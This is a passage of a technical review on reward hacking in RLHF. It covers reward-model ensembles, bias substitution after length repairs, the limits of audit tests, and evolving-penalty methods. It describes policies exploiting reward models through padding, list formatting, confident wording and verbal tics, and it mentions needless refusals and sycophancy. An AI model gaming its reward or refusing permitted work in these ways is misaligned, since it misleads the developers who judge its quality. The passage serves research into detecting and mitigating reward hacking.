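Suppose each of K reward models makes a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of K variances σ² and K(K − 1) covariances ρσ², divided by K², which simplifies to

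σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ) / K )

Suppose each reward model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. Averaging five models with ρ = 0.2 reduces the error variance to 0.36σ², the same as averaging about 2.8 independent models. With ρ = 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84σ², equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models can't reduce the variance below ρσ².

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this variance, v, to bound how much best-of-N overestimates the winning answer. If the errors are roughly normal, the answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log N) on average, where v is the variance of the average error. For N = 32 and σ = 1, the limit is 2.6 for a single model, 2.4 for five models with ρ = 0.8, and 1.6 for five with ρ = 0.2.

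Averaging reward models does not remove a bias they all share. If every model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with bullet points, so does their average, however many models there are. Under the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, that bonus multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As a developer adds reward models from the same training procedure to an ensemble, the resulting policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model. If that average is biased, the policy inherits the bias. They ran no ensemble experiments to test the result.

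Disagreement between members can't expose a shared bias either. Afrin and Shihab show that adding any quantity to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. Detecting the bias takes outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

### The first language-model experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This invented example uses half the variance, the setting that worked best for them in best-of-N:

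| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed, fools one model | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Flawed, fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two cautious rules reject the answer that fools one model, but no rule rejects the answer that fools all five.

In the experiments, a reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judgement, labelling the training pairs for much smaller reward models and later grading the results. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their random seed, which set the reward head's starting weights and the order of the data. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final result over an average single model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when the researchers flipped a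 quarter of the labels. With the cautious rules, quality never fell as N grew. In PPO training, these rules prevented such a decline with a KL coefficient of only 0.01, while a single model needed 0.2 and gave a worse policy.

This set-up favours ensembles. The only errors in the labels were random, whereas human annotators have systematic preferences that every member would learn.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

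All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But on both preference tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. When a single model picked summaries in best-of-N on a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored them above the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, reward hacking was also least frequent with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

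Ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble of reward models, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In a second task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so a cautious rule that penalises disagreement between them had little effect.

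### Mixed families, shared bases and merged weights

More recent ensembles mix models from different developers, which should differ more than models trained from different random seeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on maths using the average verdict of the policy itself and three frozen language models from other families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

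Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families provided only about as much variety as 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, whose mistakes look like errors that all four share. They also cite an audit in which nine language-model judges from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

A second test tried all 31 combinations of five reward models on maths problems, using a program to check the answers. With 32 candidates per problem, averaging all five models' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of problems. Across the tests, the full ensemble did 2.8 percentage points better than single models on average. Only 3% of the small language model's answers were correct, but 41% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, so the ensemble usually missed a correct answer when there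 was one. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including weights based on the models' error correlations, clearly beat the plain mean.

Cost pushes developers towards less varied ensembles. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward heads on one frozen language model and uses the variance of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. If the heads are linear, their average is simply another linear head:

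(1/K) Σ w_k · h = ( (1/K) Σ w_k ) · h

Only the variance across the heads adds information, and it can miss a bias that the heads share. If all ten heads put the same weight on a length direction, length adds nothing to the variance, however much a policy pads its answers. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small adapters, which change the network below the head, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

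Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues applied to reward models in 2024, merges the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one network, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single model. UMM-RM similarly trains several parallel "expert" blocks within one network and merges them by weighted averaging, and it reports less reward hacking than with an ordinary reward model. But a merged model returns only one score, so a developer can no longer see where the original models disagreed. Those models also normally need to start from the same pretrained model, because neurons in the same position in separately pretrained networks don't correspond to each other. Weight averaging therefore can't use the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

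*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Bayesian methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Model size and starting weights mattered most for accuracy and calibration, and *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. Following this recommendation may make an ensemble less useful against reward hacking, because members that start from the same tuned reward model probably all inherit its biases. Calibration on ordinary preference pairs would not show these shared biases.

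### Choosing members by what their scores depend on

A developer could instead choose members whose scores depend on different features. CART proposes combining models with complementary circuits but gives no way to measure how complementary they are. One option is to remove one feature or direction at a time from each model and record how much the score changes, relative to that model's usual score gaps. The result is a profile for each model. In this invented example, the numbers are the bonuses that three models give to an answer with each cue:

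| Model | Length | Citations | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose every long answer in the audit set contains citations and no short answer does. The three models then give identical scores, so a developer who looks for disagreement has no reason to pair A with C rather than B. The profiles show how B and C differ. A policy that pads its answers without adding citations gains 0.6 against the average of A and B, but only 0.3 against the average of A and C, and nothing against the minimum of A and C.

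A policy that adds both padding and citations still gains 0.6 in every case, and lists earn 0.2 whichever models the developer combines. Choosing which models to combine can help only where the models in the pool differ.

Some evidence suggests that reward models differ in useful ways. The DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues tested favoured padded maths solutions, while four newer models penalised them, so averaging could cancel part of the bias. But DeBERTa was no better than chance at recognising correct concise solutions, so the model that adds the most variety may also be the least accurate. Nadaf found that Skywork penalised formatting and ArmoRM rewarded it, though with only two test pairs.

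Other evidence suggests that reward models share some faults. All five of Fein and colleagues' models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. The formatting features that *SteerRM* found in Skywork also affected five other reward models built on Llama 3.1, though to different degrees. An ensemble of those six models would probably keep some formatting bias.

Nadaf also compared how the score gap between two answers develops from layer to layer in Skywork and ArmoRM. The curves correlated at 0.81 to 0.85, based on one pair of answers in each of three categories. These correlations reveal little about whether the models make the same mistakes, because the curves show the layer at which a preference appears, not what causes it. A model that rewards length and one that penalises it could form their preferences at the same depth.

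None of the ensemble studies described here chose members by examining the models' internals, and Afrin and Shihab mention no such study in their review of related work. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which combines several models when generating answers, argues that each model's weight should depend on its correlation with the others, but leaves how to make the models more diverse to future work.

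### An experiment on internal selection

A test could start with 20 reward models of similar accuracy, built on several base models and trained on the same comparisons. Researchers would form ensembles of five in different ways, before training any policy:

| How to choose the five models | What a better result from internal selection would show |
|---|---|
| At random, several times | Internal differences are useful |
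| By disagreement on audit answers | Internals add information beyond the scores |
| By response to rewritten answers | Internals reveal cues that nobody thought to test |
| By base model, one from each | Internals add information beyond a model's origin |

The third comparison matters because a developer can learn a lot without examining the models' internals. In the invented example, adding padding to some answers and citations to others would distinguish A from C. To improve on this, selecting models by their internals would have to find differences that these edits miss, perhaps through SAE features.

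All the ensembles should combine scores by the same rule and on a common scale. Taking the minimum needs particular care, because reward scores have no natural zero. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

A first stage using best-of-N would take little compute. Once all 20 models have scored the same large set of answers, researchers can use the saved scores to simulate all 15,504 possible ensembles of five. They could then check whether internal differences between an ensemble's members predict the quality of the answers it selects, after accounting for the members' accuracy and their disagreement on the audit set.

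In the second stage, researchers would train policies against the ensembles selected with each method, using several random seeds and KL coefficients. People who don't see the reward scores would compare the policies' answers at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers should also count cues such as lists and padding, since an ensemble might suppress one exploit but not another.

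If internal selection did no better than random choice, the reason might be that all 20 models learned the same annotators' biases from the preference data. To check this, researchers could train half of a second pool on data that favour length and the other half on data that favour citations, then audit the models on answers where the two cues always occur together. Internal selection should pick models from both halves, even though the audit scores give no reason to do so. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to find subtler differences between ordinary reward models.

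## Whether a correction survives policy training

Developers usually check a repaired reward model, or an ensemble, on a fixed set of answers. Training then produces a policy that writes different answers, and the repair may not hold for those. Lamparth and colleagues study one way the repair can fail, which they call reward bias substitution. After a developer removes one bias from the score, the policy can start to exploit another bias correlated with the first.

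Fel and colleagues' bird classifier moved the same concept to a new direction. Substitution can happen without such a change, even when the reward model is frozen and the edit does exactly what the developer intended.

### How a length repair creates a confidence bias

Suppose a score depends on two properties of an answer, length and confidence, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Each property is measured in standard deviations from its mean under the reference policy. Their correlation under that policy is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. A negative correlation is plausible because language models often hedge and elaborate more when unsure.

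If both properties are normally distributed, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective keeps the reference policy's spread, and its averages move by

shift = Σc / β

Here c is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix under the reference policy. With β = 1, the shifts are

length: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75

confidence: (−0.5) × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0

The policy writes longer answers but is no more confident than before. The reward for length favours hedged answers, which exactly cancels the reward for confidence. Removing the length weight ends this balance:

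| Repair | Weights (length, confidence) | Length shift | Confidence shift | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Three-quarters of the length weight removed | 0.25, 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| All of the length weight removed | 0, 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Both weights removed | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fully repairing the length bias makes answers shorter than the reference policy's and creates a confidence bias that the original policy did not have. The reward head's weight on confidence is 0.5 before and after the repair, so inspecting the head would not reveal the new bias.

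Lamparth and colleagues describe this as redirected "optimization pressure", but the total pressure can change. In the example, the repaired score moves the policy less overall, with a KL divergence of 0.125 instead of 0.375.

Rescaling the scores can undo that reduction. Removing the length weight cuts their standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.5, and many reinforcement-learning implementations rescale scores to a fixed standard deviation. Restoring the original standard deviation would increase the confidence shift from 0.5 to 0.87.

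### Five outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policy trained on the repaired score with the one trained on the original score. They check whether the average true reward changed, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the one the repair targets changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one changed |
|---|---|---|
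| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The length repair above belongs in the right-hand column, and its row depends on how length relates to quality. Suppose quality is a third property, with a weight of 1 in both the score and the true reward. Removing the length weight then changes average quality by the negative of the correlation between length and quality. Quality falls by 0.3 if longer answers from the reference policy tend to be better (a correlation of 0.3), and rises by 0.3 if they tend to be padded (a correlation of −0.3).

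That calculation doesn't involve confidence. In this model, a harmful substitution is a repair that shifts confidence and lowers quality, but the shift doesn't cause the loss of quality.

The classification also treats every change in a spurious feature as contamination, even a beneficial one. If correcting a length bias improved answers and also made the policy less sycophantic, the result would count as a contaminated success.

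### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every audit answer.

The proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit set. In all of them, the original score is length + confidence + quality, the repair removes length, and the true reward is quality. The three properties are uncorrelated in the audit answers. Every test based on those answers therefore gives the same result in all four cases, whether it measures ranking accuracy, correlation with length or agreement with the true reward.

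The cases differ only in the reference policy from which training starts. With β = 1, the formula for the shift gives:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
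| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Knowing the true reward doesn't help, because it shows how good the audit answers are, not which answers the policy will move towards.

The theorem shows that audit tests can fail, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between reward models, but a repair could still easily pass the audit and fail in training.

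The proof also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(score / β) and estimate what the optimal policy would do without training it. The estimate is unreliable when optimisation is strong. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a handful of answers can determine the estimate.

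A companion theorem states that a tester can identify the outcome from the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature under both trained policies. This is nearly true by definition, since those averages define the outcomes. The theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure, and applying it still requires some way to judge true quality. The theorem also covers policies trained with DPO.

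### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the final score for every 100 tokens in an answer. This penalty did not edit the reward model's internals. They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value of λ.

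They then tested the policies on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which have short factual answers, and had each policy state the probability that its answer was right. The AUC measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
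| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

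The proposed explanation is that reward models favour confident wording and that a length penalty discourages hedging. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The explanation also accounts for only a small part of the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 at λ = 0 to 0.43 at λ = 8, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy, and it isn't obvious why a policy that hedges less should get more trivia questions wrong. The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

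The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were of borderline statistical significance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than the original model's. Training also capped answers at 256 tokens, which left the unpenalised policy little room to become wordy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of an excessive length penalty than about the effects of removing only the bias.

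Miao and colleagues had earlier found some evidence of the same pattern when they tested a similar length penalty with PPO on three other language models. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was needless refusals. However, Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, but other models might become more sycophantic when a correction stops them from exploiting length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might favour them. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by asking each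 model separately for a verdict, they found no reliable link with length. Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or padding increased both, which suggests that sycophancy and length rise together. A developer can't assume that a length correction will increase sycophancy or that it will reduce it.

### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two length corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. They tested that study's null-space projection and Huang and colleagues' post-hoc reward calibration, which subtracts a smooth curve of score against length.

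Here is an invented case in which such a curve, simplified to a straight line, goes wrong. Two prompts have two answers each, and the original score does not depend on length within either prompt:

| Prompt | Answer length (words) | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Simple question | 200 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Complex question | 400 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
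| Complex question | 500 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Across all four answers, the score rises by 0.6 per 100 words, so calibration subtracts that amount, which brings the overall correlation between score and length to zero. But the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.6 higher than the longer one, so best-of-N would pick it.

Something similar happened in the re-test. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The average strength within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rate in the last column compares the answers that the calibrated model picked from 64 candidates with those the original model picked, adjusted for length:

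| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After projection | After calibration | Win rate after calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 50.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 48.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.2 |

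Calibration reversed the length bias in all three Skywork models and lowered the quality of the selected answers for two of the five reward models. On maths problems, it created the opposite bias, with a positive correlation in every model, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Projection worsened only the AllenAI model's choices on AlpacaEval.

Even the within-prompt correlation predicts quality poorly. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest length bias of the five, yet its choices improved slightly.

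The comparison somewhat favours projection. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. The projection direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, which suits a within-prompt test, while calibration ran with default settings. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other bias in the selected answers, so the losses could be due to overcorrection or substitution. The re-test is therefore not further evidence that substitution occurs.

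### What 30 published methods reported

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to certify a success.

Five showed a loss of true reward in at least one setting, although the loss for projection and calibration appeared only in the re-test. In one of the others, Bu and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%, and its answers were shorter than before reinforcement learning.

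Twelve works, including RRM, CROME, and the adjustment for reasoning steps by Song and colleagues, reported better policies but didn't track enough other biases to rule out substituting one bias for another. The remaining 13, including Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty, did not clearly measure whether their repair improved a policy's true reward.

This standard is demanding, and a method that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. A policy that people prefer in blind comparisons has probably improved, even if its other biases got worse. But none of the surveyed works measured confidence in a trained policy's answers, so none could have detected the shift seen in the length-penalty experiment.

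### Recommended tests

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a set of checks that a developer can run before relying on a repair:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Use the original and repaired scores for best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run, and judge the answers independently | Whether answers improve |
| Track length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever bias the repair targets | Substitution |
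| Report the spread of scores before and after the repair | A change in the effective KL penalty |
| Repeat with at least two reference policies from different model families | A repair that works from only one starting point |
| If answers get worse, try weaker versions of the repair | Whether the repair was too strong or removed something useful |
| Build the repair from at least two audit sets, such as one labelled by people and one by a language model | A result that depends on who labelled the data |

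The judge should not share the reward model's criteria, or it may reward the same faults.

Best-of-N takes the least compute of these tests because it needs no training, but it can miss biases that appear only after long optimisation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which planted biases usually spread fast, with the exploited behaviour rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. One formatting bias spread much more slowly, apparently because the required structure was hard for the policy to produce. A short run could make such a bias look harmless.

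In the two-property example, the weights in the reward head and the correlations in the reference policy's answers are enough to predict the confidence bias. For a real model, a researcher could use SAE features or concept directions to list what else the score responds to, then measure which of those properties correlate with the repaired one. This would give a shortlist of biases to track in the trained policy, but no one seems to have tried it.

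### Limits of the result

A clean result covers only the biases measured. A policy might keep the same length, confidence and sycophancy but start inventing quotations. This is a realistic concern for the reward model in the length-penalty experiment. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which Wang and colleagues tested 17 properties of the answers this model preferred. They found that the model rewarded ten properties that a language-model judge disliked, including a made-up quotation from a named official.

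The classification also relies on averages. If a repair made a policy overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about history, its average confidence would not change. Breaking the results down by topic would reveal both errors.

In practice, no average stays exactly the same, so a tester has to decide how large a change counts. By default, Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the statistical noise. But noise shrinks as the sample grows, so in a large enough study even a trivial change in confidence would downgrade a success to a contaminated one. A threshold based on how much people care about the change would be more useful.

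A repair that shifts another bias can still be worthwhile. Most developers would accept slightly more confident wording if the repair prevented a large increase in padding. That decision depends on the size of each change and its effect on users, which the five labels don't record.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a reply to the theorems or an independent replication of the length-penalty experiment. It also seems that no one has reported how confidence changes in a policy trained on an internally edited reward.

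### Finding new exploits during training

The later paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that looks for unlisted biases while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and can propose one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks every answer against the active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the answer's score.

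They compared this with training on the reward model alone, using outside benchmarks to judge quality:

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Story writing, best | Story writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, its scores kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A list of likely biases written in advance would probably not include either habit.

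The "Okay" habit is also a small test of substitution. It grew the same way with or without the penalties until one explicitly targeted it. Penalties on other habits therefore didn't prevent this one, and there is no sign that they encouraged it. Some exploits may be independent of each other, in which case a developer has to remove each one separately.

Baldo and colleagues also tried a permanent repair by retraining the reward model on the behaviours that Dynalize had found in a policy that was exploiting it. Policies still hacked the retrained model, and adding the evolving penalties to it still gave better results than using it alone. The retraining may have left some of the old weaknesses in place, or the policies may have found new ones.
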